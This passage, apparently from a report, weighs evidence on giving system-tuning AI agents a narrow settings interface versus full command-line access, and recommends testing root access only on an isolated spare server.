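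Other evidence suggests that a few well-chosen settings provide most of the benefit. Liargkovas and colleagues let TuxBot adjust between one and 41 settings on three database workloads. It gained little with one or two settings, but improved performance by 217% with eight and by 156% with all 41. A second system, MLOS, did best with four. More settings gave both systems more ways to go wrong. The result is not conclusive, because one of the three databases, Silo, responds unusually strongly to tuning.

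In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code did much better through SchedCP's tools than with every permission on the machine, which is further evidence against the idea that full access gets the best results. However, those tools also gave the agent more information, so the narrower access may not be the reason. None of these studies compares a command line with a narrow interface using the same agent, tasks and information, which would be necessary to measure any performance lost by narrowing access.

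The evidence favours adding a clock limit to the power-saving agent's interface over giving the agent a command line. An operator who suspects the agent could find something better can give it root access on a spare server that holds no one else's programs or data. If the agent finds a useful new setting there, engineers can measure a safe range for it and add it to the interface for the rest of the cluster.
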